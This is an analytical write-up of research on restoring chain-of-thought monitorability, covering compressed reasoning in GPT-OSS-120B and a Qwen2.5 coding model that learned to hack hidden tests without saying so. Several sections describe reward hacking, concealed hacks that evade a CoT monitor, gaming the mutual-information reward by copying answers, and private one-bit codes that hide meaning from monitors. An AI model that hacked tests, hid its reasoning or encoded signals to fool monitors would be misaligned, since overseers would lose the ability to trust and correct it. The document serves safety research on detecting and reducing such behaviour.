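The constraint compares the model in training with a reference policy, which is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. After the same prompt and the same CoT, the two should give similar probabilities to each output. Anwar and colleagues measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_o \frac{\big(\pi_\theta(o\mid x,z)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid x,z)\big)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid x,z)}.$$

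Here $\pi_\theta(o\mid x,z)$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o\mid x,z)$ are the probabilities that the model in training and the reference policy, respectively, assign to output $o$ after prompt $x$ and CoT $z$. Training maximises the lower-tail reward while keeping this divergence, averaged over prompts and CoTs, at or below $\epsilon$.

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write either of two programs after a given CoT. If the trained model writes them with probabilities 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.36. If it always writes the first program, the divergence is 1. The researchers used budgets between 0.2 and 1, so the outputs that follow a CoT can change noticeably but not completely.

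KL divergence is more commonly used for this kind of limit. Chi-squared divergence is much stricter when training makes a rare output common, because it divides by the output's original probability. The table compares the two measures for a CoT that can lead to two outputs.

| Change in the probability of one output | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 80% | 0.19 nats | 0.36 |
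| From 1% to 10% | 0.14 nats | 0.82 |

The second change has a smaller KL divergence than the first, but its chi-squared divergence is more than twice as large. Anwar and colleagues cite Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025), who found the chi-squared divergence to be the more robust safeguard.

### Balancing the reward and the constraint

The two parts of the objective can conflict, so the researchers combine them with an adjustable weight $\beta$:

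$$\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,(\text{lower-tail reward}) - \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\,(\text{divergence}-\epsilon).$$

As $\beta$ rises, weight shifts from the reward for informative reasoning to the constraint that keeps outputs close to the reference policy. On the coding task, $\beta$ started at 0.05, which gives the reward about 95% of the weight, and could rise as high as 50, which gives the constraint about 98%.

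A controller adjusts $\beta$ during training, raising it when the divergence exceeds the budget $\epsilon$ and lowering it when the divergence is below the budget. It responds to both the current gap and the gap accumulated over earlier steps. Motahareh Sohrabi and colleagues (2024) designed this type of controller for constrained training. Lowering $\beta$ shifts weight back to the reward, so $\epsilon$ works as a target as well as a limit. The divergence can exceed $\epsilon$ for a while before the controller corrects it.

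The method also separates the two pressures by token. Training adjusts a model's weights using gradients, which indicate how each weight should change to improve a score. The gradient from the MI reward passes only through the CoT tokens, and the gradient from the divergence passes only through the output tokens.

A model can raise the mutual information (MI) between its chain of thought (CoT) and the program it writes in two ways. It can write reasoning that contains more information about the program, which is what the developer wants, or it can change the program to match the reasoning, for example by adding a comment that repeats an odd phrase from its CoT. Restricting the MI gradient to CoT tokens gives the model no direct reward for changing the program. Restricting the divergence gradient to output tokens prevents the model from satisfying the constraint by avoiding CoTs for which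 its output distribution differs from the reference policy's.

The separation is incomplete because the same weights produce the reasoning and the output. The method needs the constraint because an update meant to improve the reasoning can also change the output.

### Why overall behaviour stays free to change

Anwar and colleagues reject a more obvious safeguard, which would limit changes in the model's overall outputs for a prompt, whatever reasoning comes before them. It is hard to compute because it requires averaging over every CoT the model might write, and it would also let the model change what its reasoning means.

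Suppose half of a model's CoTs look benign and lead to honest code 99% of the time, while the other half state a hacking plan and lead to a hack 99% of the time. The model could swap the outcomes, so that benign-looking CoTs lead to hacks and stated hacking plans lead to honest code. It would still hack half the time, so a limit on overall outputs would not prevent the swap. Mutual information would also stay the same, but the CoTs would now mislead any monitor that took them literally.

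The conditional constraint heavily penalizes this swap. After a benign-looking CoT, the probability of a hack rises from 1% under the reference policy to 99% under the trained model, which gives a chi-squared divergence of about 97. In general, a CoT has to lead the reference policy to roughly the same outputs as the trained model, so the constraint penalizes using a CoT with a meaning that only the trained model has learned.

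In exchange, the constraint leaves the model free to choose different CoTs. The overall probability of an output is its probability after each CoT, averaged over the CoTs the model writes:

$$\pi_\theta(O\mid X) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid X)}\big[\pi_\theta(O\mid X,Z)\big].$$

Suppose a model hacks on 90% of rollouts because 90% of its CoTs always lead to hacks and the other 10% always lead to correct code. If training reverses these shares, hacking drops to 10% with no divergence. The opposite change, from mostly correct code to mostly hacks, would also cause no divergence. The constraint therefore only partly achieves behavioural conservatism. It discourages behaviour changes that bypass the CoT but allows those that go through it, whether good or bad.

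### Revelation and replacement

This freedom gives a model two ways to become more monitorable. It can keep its behaviour and start to describe it openly (revelation), or it can change both its reasoning and its behaviour (replacement). Anwar and colleagues illustrate both with the toy coding case they also use for mutual information, which has four cells:

| | Code solves the task | Code hacks the tests |
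|---|---|---|
| CoT looks benign | Ordinary solution | Concealed hack |
| CoT states a hacking plan | Plan not carried out | Open hack |

If a model mostly writes concealed hacks, revelation moves probability from those hacks down the right-hand column to open ones, while replacement moves it across the top row to ordinary solutions. The next table compares the results using invented numbers, for a model that always carries out the plans it states.

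| | Concealed hacks | Open hacks | Ordinary solutions | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.02 bits |
| After revelation | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.27 bits |
| After replacement | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.27 bits |

Revelation and replacement raise mutual information by the same amount, but the model still hacks 90% of the time after revelation and only 20% of the time after replacement. A monitor that flags every stated plan would catch 11% of hacks before training, 89% after revelation and 50% after replacement. Judged by recall alone, revelation would look better, even though replacement leaves far fewer hacks and no more concealed ones.

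The objective doesn't favor either route, so which one the model takes depends on what it could already do and how easily training can reach each route. If training could only make existing CoTs more or less common, the model would need to write ordinary solutions at least sometimes to take the replacement route, and to hack openly at least sometimes to take the revelation route. Real models can also produce new kinds of CoT, so these limits are less strict in practice. But a kind of CoT that the model almost never writes is effectively unavailable, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model samples.

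Training can replace concealed hacks with ordinary solutions without violating the conditional constraint, even though both follow benign-looking reasoning. The constraint applies to each full CoT separately, and benign-looking CoTs can lead to different outputs. For example, the reference policy might usually write hardcoded answers after a vague paragraph and correct code after a worked-out algorithm. The model can write the second kind of CoT more often without changing what follows either kind.

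A limit on overall outputs would hold the model's hacking rate roughly constant, which would allow revelation but block most replacement. This could suit a researcher who wants to study a model's bad behaviour without removing it, but a developer who wants fewer hacks would prefer the conditional constraint.

Earlier training can influence which route a model can take. In the coding experiment, the starting model had earned reward for passing the visible tests and for reasoning that the monitor judged honest. Stating a plan to hack risked losing the monitor reward, so open hacks probably became hard for the model to reach, but it could still produce ordinary solutions. Anwar and colleagues therefore expected replacement, and most of the experiment's evidence supports this. A model might not have that alternative if the problems were too hard for it to solve honestly.

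### Copying the answer into the reasoning

A CoT that contains the whole output predicts it perfectly. If a model stated its answer at the end of every CoT, it could earn a high reward without explaining anything. A monitor could still see the answer in such a CoT before the model acts on it, but the CoT would add no information beyond what is in the output.

The conditional constraint does not prevent copying here. When a CoT states an answer, the reference policy will usually give the same answer, so copying it does not increase the divergence.

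*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* gives three reasons to expect little copying. Models tend to reason step by step. Their output isn't fully determined while they are still writing the CoT, so they can't simply copy it from the start. The reward compares CoTs within a group, so repeating an answer brings no reward if the other CoTs predict the same answer.

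These reasons have limits. A model has often reached its answer by the end of its reasoning, and it can restate a short answer there. The comparison within the group removes the benefit of copying only when the rollouts agree. When they disagree, copying can help, and the model learns most from those prompts.

The researchers found no copying of this kind in their main experiments with the earlier reward. They suspected the models might not have known enough about the reward to exploit it, so they ran a stress test on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They trained it for 500 steps on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with three prompts. One was ordinary, one described the evaluator as rewarding reasoning that makes the answer predictable, and one described the MI estimator and how to exploit it. For comparison, they also trained it with a task reward under two of the prompts.

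| Reward | Prompt | CoTs with at least two copies of the answer | Explicit gaming | MI estimate | Coverage (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | Ordinary | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.051 | 3.81 |
| MI | Says predictability earns reward | 55.1% | 0.9% | 0.064 | 3.52 |
| MI | Explains how to exploit the estimator | 26.0% | 1.1% | 0.058 | 3.81 |
| Task | Ordinary | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.039 | 3.82 |
| Task | Explains how to exploit the estimator | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.041 | 3.85 |

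A separate language model labelled a rollout as explicit gaming if it detected an intentional attempt to exploit the grading. In one such rollout, the CoT included the remark that stating the answer "yields high MI". The researchers conclude that gaming is rare and does not meaningfully affect the MI estimate.

When the prompt said that predictability earns reward, the share of CoTs with repeated copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. The MI estimate rose by about a quarter, and coverage fell, so the CoTs contained less of the reasoning behind the answer. The prompt alone doesn't account for the copying, because explaining the exploit under the task reward raised repeated copying only from 0.6% to 2.0%, compared with 26.0% under the MI reward. The low rate of explicit gaming probably excludes much of this behaviour, since a model can copy its answer without stating any intention to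 exploit the reward.

The researchers also used this test to check whether a model was making its outputs artificially different from one another, which would make each easier to match to its CoT. They measured the overlap between outputs with Self-BLEU, a score where 1 means the texts are nearly identical. Under the MI reward, Self-BLEU was 0.781 with the ordinary prompt and 0.763 and 0.769 with the other two, so those two prompts barely increased the variety of the outputs.

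This stress test used the earlier form of the reward, without the conditional constraint, but the result is still relevant to the October method because the constraint wouldn't penalise copying the answer into the CoT. In ten sample rollouts from the customer-support test, nearly every CoT from the retrained model ends with "Final answer: yes" before the model answers yes. The reward may not have caused this habit, since the same CoTs also cite the internal evidence for the answer, and the original model often stated its answer in its CoT too, before it was trained to conceal defects. The examples show that a high MI reward on short answers is weak evidence of a good explanation, so an evaluation also needs to check whether the CoT contains the reasoning behind the answer.

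### Inventing a code that no monitor can read

The earlier reward did not discourage reasoning that only the model can decode, such as the Korean text about travel costs in the equation-solving experiment. The prompt in that experiment encouraged the model to think in various languages, because the researchers wanted to see whether it would develop a code. The monitor could read ordinary foreign-language reasoning well.

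The researchers address this problem mainly with the conditional constraint. The reference policy would be unlikely to get the solution to an equation from a story about travel costs, so a model that did so reliably would show a large divergence. The constraint works somewhat like the researchers' earlier suggestion to compute the reward with another model's probabilities, but here the other model is an earlier version of the trained model. On the coding task, the old and new models wrote correct code about equally often when given the same CoTs from the new model, so there was little sign that training had changed how those CoTs affected success.

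The constraint discourages only new codes. If the starting model already attaches private meanings to its words, the reference policy does too, so the constraint does not penalize using them. This is a particular concern for models that learned to conceal their reasoning in earlier training, which are among the models the method is meant to repair.

Even a new private code can fit within the budget if it is small. Suppose that after a certain kind of CoT the reference policy is equally likely to write a hack or an honest program. The trained model could start such CoTs with "So" before a hack and "Thus" before an honest program. The first word would then indicate the type of program, but only the model could decode it. The resulting divergence is exactly 1, the largest budget in the experiments. A standard inequality between KL and chi-squared divergence shows that a budget of 1 allows at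 most one bit of such private meaning per output on average, and a budget of 0.4 allows about half a bit. One bit can encode the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the program is a hack. Because the budget limits an average, even the complete swap of meanings described above would fit within a budget of 1 if it affected only one CoT in a hundred.

A model may be unlikely to find such codes in practice. The MI gradient doesn't reach the output tokens, so training doesn't directly teach the model to respond to a hidden signal. Anwar and colleagues also cite Artur Zolkowski and colleagues (2025), who found that the leading models of the time had only limited ability to hide reasoning in ordinary-looking text. That evidence is more than a year old, and more capable models may be better at hiding their reasoning.

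None of the October experiments tests the constraint while giving the model extra reward for misleading a monitor, the incentive that led to the Korean text. A direct test would repeat the equation task with the constraint in place and check whether the reference policy, or an unrelated model, could still work out the answers from the CoTs.

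## First test: reasoning shortened to save tokens

Every token of reasoning takes time and money, so developers often train models to reason briefly. Anwar and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-120B, then measured how much monitorability the model had lost and how much their added training stage could restore without lengthening the reasoning again.

### A length penalty that waits for correct answers

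The researchers trained the model on GPQA-main, a set of 448 science questions, using a reward adapted from *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026). The model writes eight responses to each question and earns 1 point for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If all eight are correct, responses longer than the median are penalized. The penalty rises linearly with length, from 0 at the median to the full point for the longest response.

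Suppose eight correct responses are 200, 250, 300, 350, 450, 500, 600 and 800 tokens long, so the median is 400. The four shortest keep their full reward, while the reward drops to 0.5 for the 600-token response and to 0 for the 800-token response. If any of the eight were wrong, there would be no length penalty.

Li and colleagues added this condition so that a model would not cut its reasoning on problems it had yet to master, but it only works for a while. In all their experiments, prolonged compression eventually led the model to give wrong answers with no reasoning, because failing every attempt at a question avoids the penalty. They recommend stopping compression when accuracy starts to decline steadily, then training for accuracy alone. Their recipe cut average response length by 20–40% with similar or better accuracy.

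Anwar and colleagues shortened the CoT much more. Its median length on GPQA-Diamond, the benchmark's highest-quality subset, fell from 881 tokens to 367 after 100 training steps and to 261 after 200, a cut of 70%. They then ran monitorability post-training from each of these two checkpoints, with divergence budgets (ε) of 0.5 and 1. This second stage also used questions from GPQA-main.

They tested the models on GPQA-Diamond and on two benchmarks from outside the training data, MMLU-Pro and AIME. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and they used all 60 problems from 2024 and 2025. The models may have seen the GPQA-Diamond questions during training. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, notes that GPQA's question sets are nested, so all 198 Diamond questions are also in GPQA-main, and Anwar and colleagues don't mention removing them from the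 training set. Results on the other two benchmarks are therefore better evidence that the effect generalises.

### Scoring legibility and coverage

The scoring method comes from Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, who work at Google DeepMind. A judge model gives each CoT two scores from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text unaided, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The judge's instructions include examples for a question about the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4:

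| Chain of thought | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the Pythagorean theorem and works through the arithmetic | 4 | 4 |
| Gives all the arithmetic but doesn't name the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Only computes the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Gives the complete argument in German, though the question is in English | 0 | 4 |

Anwar and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna as the judge and defined the monitorability score as the geometric mean of the two scores, √(legibility × coverage). A CoT with 4 for legibility and 3 for coverage scores √12, or about 3.46. A zero on either scale makes the monitorability score zero, since a complete argument is useless to a reader who can't understand it. The model wrote four CoTs per question. The mean score averages all of their scores, while the worst-case score averages only the lowest score for each question.

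Emmons and colleagues checked their judge by damaging good CoTs, for example by encoding the text or deleting paragraphs, and the scores fell as expected. They score a CoT only when its answer is correct, because a model confused by a hard question often writes worse reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a proposal for what developers should publish, also recommends measuring legibility on tasks the model solves. Anwar and colleagues don't mention filtering out incorrect answers. Their compressed models answer more questions incorrectly, so some of the drop in score may come from confusion rather than omitted steps.

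### How much monitorability came back

After 200 steps of compression, the mean score had fallen from 3.794 to 3.480 on GPQA-Diamond, from 3.869 to 3.628 on AIME, and from 3.958 to 3.872 on MMLU-Pro. About half of each drop had occurred by step 100.

For each recovery, the researchers report the percentage of the token savings that remains and the percentage of the lost score that post-training regains. On GPQA-Diamond, post-training the 200-step model at ε = 1 raised the median length from 261 to 384 tokens and the mean score from 3.480 to 3.657. Compression had saved 881 − 261 = 620 tokens, and 881 − 384 = 497 of those remain saved, which is 80%. Compression had lowered the mean score by 0.314 points, and post-training regained 0.177, which is 56%. Although most of the savings remain, the CoT is 47% longer than the compressed one.

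The next table gives both percentages for every starting point and budget, averaged over two training runs.

| Test set and compression steps | Savings kept, ε = 0.5 | Loss recovered, ε = 0.5 | Savings kept, ε = 1 | Loss recovered, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, 100 | 76.8% | 58.9% | 37.5% | 74.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond, 200 | 85.0% | 39.4% | 80.2% | 56.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, 100 | 65.7% | 54.3% | 35.1% | 78.9% |
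| MMLU-Pro, 200 | 87.0% | 39.5% | 82.2% | 42.4% |
| AIME, 100 | 61.3% | 11.5% | 21.1% | 54.4% |
| AIME, 200 | 83.5% | 29.3% | 72.5% | 23.6% |

These results don't support the abstract's phrase "most or all". Recovery exceeds half in 6 of the 12 cases and ranges from 11.5% to 78.9%. Only one of the six recoveries from the 200-step model exceeds half. On the worst-case scores, recovery also exceeds half in 6 of 12 cases, and it ranges from 29.8% to 78.0%. On LessWrong, Anwar and colleagues wrote instead that monitorability "improves in all cases", which fits the data.

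The percentages can also make small changes look large. The 78.9% recovery on MMLU-Pro is a gain of 0.038 points, because the loss from compression in the first 100 steps was only 0.048 points.

Raising the budget from 0.5 to 1 recovered more monitorability on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro but used more tokens. The tradeoff was especially poor for the 100-step model on GPQA-Diamond, where recovery rose by 16 percentage points but the retained token savings fell by 39. A looser budget probably lengthens the reasoning because the controller can give the MI reward more weight. On AIME, the larger budget recovered slightly less monitorability from the 200-step model and used more tokens, though 60 problems are too few to support a firm conclusion.

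### Would it have been enough to stop earlier?

A developer who finds a compressed model too hard to read has a cheaper option, which is to go back to an earlier checkpoint. The paper's own data allow this comparison. The 100-step model, with no post-training at all, is close in length to the 200-step model after post-training at ε = 1:

| Test set | Model | Median tokens | Mean score | Worst-case score |
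|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 100 steps, no post-training | 367 | 3.617 | 3.335 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 200 steps, then post-training | 384 | 3.657 | 3.444 |
| MMLU-Pro | 100 steps, no post-training | 115 | 3.910 | 3.814 |
| MMLU-Pro | 200 steps, then post-training | 119 | 3.908 | 3.813 |
| AIME | 100 steps, no post-training | 1,583 | 3.734 | 3.474 |
| AIME | 200 steps, then post-training | 1,637 | 3.685 | 3.493 |

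Post-training mostly returned the model to about where it had been halfway through compression. Compared with that earlier version, the post-trained model does better on GPQA-Diamond, mainly in the worst-case score, and almost the same on MMLU-Pro. On AIME, its mean score is lower even though its reasoning is slightly longer.

Anwar and colleagues judge the trade-off differently. They plot recovery against savings and draw a straight line from the original model to the compressed one. Most of their results lie above that line, but the plain 100-step model would too. On GPQA-Diamond, it has 83% of the 200-step model's savings and avoids 44% of its loss. Removing the first tokens reduces monitorability relatively little, so the line is easy to beat. Even so, three of the four mean results on AIME fall below it.

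The experiment also lacks a control to isolate the effect of the MI reward. Li and colleagues found that compression led to a "telegraphic" style full of sentence fragments. When they dropped the length penalty and trained for accuracy again, the reasoning grew longer and largely reverted to ordinary language. Some of the recovery here might therefore have happened under any further training without a length penalty. The control would be to train the same compressed models for accuracy alone and compare them with the MI-trained models at equal length.

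*Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer CoTs are typically easier to monitor, so length matters for the comparison. Post-training lengthened the reasoning in every case, including that of the original, uncompressed model. At ε = 1, that model's median CoT on GPQA-Diamond grew from 881 to 1,269 tokens, while its score rose only from 3.794 to 3.844.

### What a loss of 0.3 points means

For a perfectly legible CoT, a drop in coverage from 4 to 3 lowers the combined score by 0.54, and a drop from 4 to 2 lowers it by 1.17. An average loss of 0.314 could therefore mean that almost six in ten CoTs lost one coverage point, or that just over a quarter lost two. The second case would be worse for a monitor, because an argument missing several important steps is much easier to misread than one with a single gap.

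Compression lowered GPT-OSS-120B's coverage on GPQA-Diamond by 0.435 points on the 4-point scale, from 3.670 to 3.235, though the model still wrote down most of its reasoning. Emmons and colleagues tested five leading models of 2025 on hard tasks and found average coverage between 95.3% and 99.4% of the maximum, a range of 0.16 points on a 4-point scale. They considered these differences "mostly negligible". The judges and questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but the loss from compression is clearly larger than the usual variation between models.

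Neither score measures how many bad actions a monitor would miss, because the model was answering exam questions and had nothing to hide. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They used three methods to shorten the reasoning of three smaller models, then gave each model a cue that could sway its answer. A monitor had to tell from the CoT whether the cue had swayed the answer. They scored the monitor from 0 to 1 on how well it caught influenced answers without flagging others.

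When the cue was a user's opinion, the score never fell by more than 0.08, even when CoTs were up to 70% shorter. Biased hints in medical questions were harder to detect after heavy compression. The tightest length limit lowered the score by more than 0.2 on all three models, and one model's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. In some cases the shortened CoT no longer mentioned the hint, and in others it presented the hint as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached by itself. The drop in score depended more on how much a model's reasoning had shrunk than on its final length.

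The 70% cut on GPQA-Diamond is in the range where Lewis-Lim and colleagues found results from no loss to serious loss. One sentence is enough to show a monitor that a user's opinion mattered, and a short CoT can keep that sentence. Every missing step lowers coverage, whether or not a monitor would have needed it.

High coverage doesn't show that the model used the steps it wrote down, either. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that it is hard to tell from the text which steps influence a model's answer, especially when the answer is correct. Anwar and colleagues tested separately whether the written reasoning influenced the answers of the same compressed models. Post-training slightly raised the share of CoTs with at least one stretch of reasoning that did.

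### Accuracy on the questions themselves

Compression also made the model worse at its tasks, and by much more on AIME than elsewhere. Post-training at ε = 1 regained part of that loss in most cases:

| Model | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| 100 compression steps | 46.5% | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| 100 steps, then post-training | 46.3% | 78.0% | 71.7% |
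| 200 compression steps | 44.3% | 75.5% | 58.8% |
| 200 steps, then post-training | 46.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% |

Anwar and colleagues describe the effect of compression on performance as slight. That is reasonable for GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, but the model lost 19 points on AIME. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, without tools, the model solves about 80% of AIME problems with its reasoning effort set to medium and 50–56% with it set to low. That drop of 24 to 30 points is somewhat larger than the one from compression.

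Post-training did not reward correct answers, so the gains on AIME probably come from the longer reasoning. They are still good evidence that the method does not make a model more predictable by making it less capable. AIME accuracy is also where the post-trained 200-step model has an advantage over stopping at 100 steps, 64.2% against 60.8%, although the difference is about eight answers in 240.

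### Training on the weakest reasoning or on the average

To test the lower-tail objective, the researchers also trained models to maximise the plain average of the MI reward. The lower-tail version had higher mean and worst-case scores on all three test sets at both budgets, whether training started from the original or the 200-step model.

The lower-tail version's advantage was very small when training started from the original model, as little as 0.001 points on MMLU-Pro. When training started from the 200-step model, the advantage on GPQA-Diamond was about 0.10 points in the mean score and 0.13 to 0.15 in the worst-case score. The objective was supposed to produce a larger gain in the worst case, as it did there, but on AIME at ε = 0.5 the mean gained slightly more. The comparison doesn't include CoT lengths, so part of the advantage may come from longer reasoning.

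The absolute scores in this comparison don't match those in the main results. For the 200-step model after post-training at ε = 1, the paper reports a mean GPQA-Diamond score of 3.465 here and 3.657 in the main results, without explaining the difference. The difference is larger than the effect being tested, so only scores within the same comparison can safely be compared.

### Can the model shape its reasoning on request?

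Anwar and colleagues also tested whether post-training made the model better at manipulating its CoT, using CoT-Control (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026). CoT-Control measures how well a model follows instructions about how it writes its reasoning. A model that is good at this has more control over what a monitor sees. Each model answered GPQA questions under nine types of constraint, which gave 3,969 responses per model.

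A shorter CoT gives the model fewer chances to break a rule, so the researchers adjusted the results for length. Yueh-Han and colleagues had found that compliance is roughly inversely proportional to length raised to the power 0.368. Under this relationship, cutting a CoT to a third of its length raises compliance by about half even if the model's control hasn't changed. The adjusted figures estimate compliance at the original model's median length in this test, 681 tokens.

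| Model | Median tokens | Compliance | Length-adjusted compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 681 | 3.17% | 3.17% |
| 100 compression steps | 315 | 8.64% | 6.51% |
| 200 compression steps | 230 | 9.05% | 6.07% |
| 200 steps, then post-training at ε = 0.5 | 287 | 8.18% | 5.95% |
| 200 steps, then post-training at ε = 1 | 311 | 9.32% | 6.99% |

Post-training changed adjusted compliance very little, from 6.07% to 5.95% at the smaller budget and to 6.99% at the larger one (ε = 1). The researchers conclude that it did not meaningfully improve the model's control. Most of the rise at the larger budget comes from the length adjustment, since unadjusted compliance increased by only 0.27 points.

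Compression had a much larger effect, roughly doubling adjusted compliance. Post-training did not reverse this, so the repaired model still had about twice the original model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that reinforcement learning can increase this kind of control. Still, every model here followed the instructions less than 10% of the time.

The test is limited as evidence about manipulation, because a model could be bad at obeying explicit instructions about form but good at choosing to leave out an incriminating plan, or the reverse. The paper also gives no controllability result for the original model after post-training, so it remains unknown whether the added stage increases control in an uncompressed model.

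## Second test: code that passes visible tests and hides its failures

The compression experiment used exam questions, which give a model little reason to conceal anything, so it couldn't show whether the added stage helps a monitor catch misbehaviour. Anwar and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had learned, in earlier training under a monitor, to hack most coding problems without saying so. They used MBPP and counted a program as a hack if it passed the two visible tests but failed the hidden one. On problems kept out of training, 86.3% of the model's programs were hacks, and a CoT monitor caught 1.4% of them.

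After monitorability post-training, the model hacked about a quarter of the time, and the monitor caught a little over a third of the hacks. Most of the improvement came from the drop in hacking, and a smaller part came from reasoning that revealed hacks.

### The recovery runs

Before any recovery training, the researchers chose the model that hacked most out of three candidates. They post-trained it on 782 MBPP problems and kept the other 192 for evaluation. Each run lasted 3,000 training steps.

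For the evaluation, each trained model wrote four programs per held-out problem, or 768 in total. The monitor had the same design and instructions as the one in the earlier training, and again did not see the code.

The starting model had trained against such a monitor, so its 1.4% may partly reflect habits that fool this particular monitor. A different monitor might have caught more hacks from the start. The paper leaves tests with other monitors to future work.

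The researchers tried four divergence budgets and a version with no constraint. The table gives averages across runs, with one standard error.

| Training | Runs | Hacks | Correct programs | Recall on hacks | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| ε = 0.2 | 3 | 43.9 ± 1.3% | 38.2 ± 1.4% | 26.6 ± 5.3% | 4.3 ± 0.4% |
| ε = 0.4 | 5 | 26.6 ± 2.9% | 48.6 ± 1.6% | 37.4 ± 7.2% | 3.9 ± 0.8% |
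| ε = 0.5 | 3 | 20.5 ± 7.5% | 30.4 ± 12.1% | 40.5 ± 8.2% | 14.9 ± 9.6% |
| ε = 1 | 3 | 32.8 ± 12.1% | 38.5 ± 6.4% | 54.5 ± 13.7% | 11.8 ± 5.1% |
| No constraint | 3 | 10.7 ± 7.5% | 20.7 ± 12.0% | 54.5 ± 4.5% | 20.1 ± 8.5% |

The main setting, ε = 0.4, produced the most correct programs and the fewest false alarms of any trained version. Training without the constraint led to the least hacking and tied for the highest recall, but only a fifth of the programs were correct, and the monitor wrongly flagged a fifth of the non-hacks.

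Even at ε = 0.4, the model fell well short of what Qwen2.5-7B can do. In the researchers' earlier work, that model solved about 69% of MBPP problems.

### Uneven results at looser budgets

A standard error of 12 points over three runs means that individual runs typically differ from the average by about 21 points. The share of correct programs varied that much among the unconstrained runs and among the runs at ε = 0.5, where it collapsed during training in one of the three. At ε = 1 the share did not collapse, but hacking varied just as widely. The five runs at ε = 0.4 were much more consistent, and their shares of correct programs were typically within 4 points of the average. Their recall still typically varied by about 16 points, which matters to a developer who will run the stage only once.

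The gap between ε = 0.4 and ε = 0.5 may be partly luck. If a third of all runs collapsed at either budget, there would still be a 13% chance of five runs in a row without a collapse. More runs would show whether 0.4 is safely inside the stable range or close to its edge.

Anwar and colleagues chose ε = 0.4 before looking at the held-out problems, based on recall and false-positive rates over the last 100 steps of training. Over those steps, it averaged 24.6% recall and had the lowest false-positive rate, 3.2%. As with the settings of the earlier reward, this choice required knowing which programs were hacks, and the table shows that a poor choice can make the results worse.

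### Which programs count as hacks

*Countdown-Code* (2026), a paper on how reward hacking emerges and spreads, warns that a hacking rate should be calculated only from programs that pass the visible tests. A program that fails them has neither solved the problem nor exploited the loophole, so including it lowers the rate and makes an incapable model look honest.

Among programs that passed the visible tests, the two versions hacked about equally often. Without the constraint, 31% of programs passed, and about 34% of those were hacks. At ε = 0.4, 75% passed, and about 35% of those were hacks. The unconstrained model's overall hacking rate was lower (10.7% versus 26.6%) because more of its programs failed the visible tests.

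A program can also pass visible tests and fail hidden ones because of an unintentional bug. *Countdown-Code* therefore used a separate monitor to confirm cheating by checking the code for values copied from the tests or hardcoded answers. Anwar and colleagues counted a program as a hack whenever it passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

In their earlier work, they trained a model on all three MBPP tests, so that hacking earned nothing, and 7.0% of its programs still counted as hacks. If 7 of the 26.6 percentage points at ε = 0.4 were also honest mistakes, which a monitor looking for signs of cheating should not flag, the monitor's recall on deliberate hacks would be about 51% instead of 37%. The true share of honest mistakes is unknown, and it may have risen during recovery because the model was attempting more real solutions.

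### What an overseer gains

An overseer who relies on the monitor cares most about the hacks it misses. The starting model wrote 663 hacks in 768 programs and the monitor caught 9, so 654 went undetected, or 85% of all programs. The five recovered models at ε = 0.4 together wrote 1,023 hacks in 3,840 programs. The monitor caught 369, so the number undetected was, by coincidence, also 654, but this was only 17% of all programs.

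The share of undetected hacks therefore fell to a fifth of its original level. Hacks became 3.2 times rarer, while the share of hacks the monitor missed became only 1.5 times smaller. Changing one factor at a time gives the same picture:

| | Undetected hacks, share of all programs |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 85% |
| Recovered hacking rate, original detection | 26% |
| Original hacking rate, recovered detection | 55% |
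| Recovered hacking rate and detection | 17% |

The monitor still misses about 63% of the remaining hacks. (Pooling the counts across runs gives 64%, because runs with more hacks then get more weight.) So a program from the recovered model can't be trusted just because the monitor didn't flag it.

Better detection also contributed. The monitor caught hacks in 1.2% of the starting model's programs and 9.6% of the recovered models' programs, an eightfold increase even though there were far fewer hacks. Training therefore did more than remove well-hidden hacks and leave obvious ones that were already there, which would have raised recall without making any reasoning more open. The monitor's false-positive rate rose by only about one point, so it didn't become much quicker to flag everything. The original rate of 2.9% is rough because it comes from 3 flags among 105 programs.

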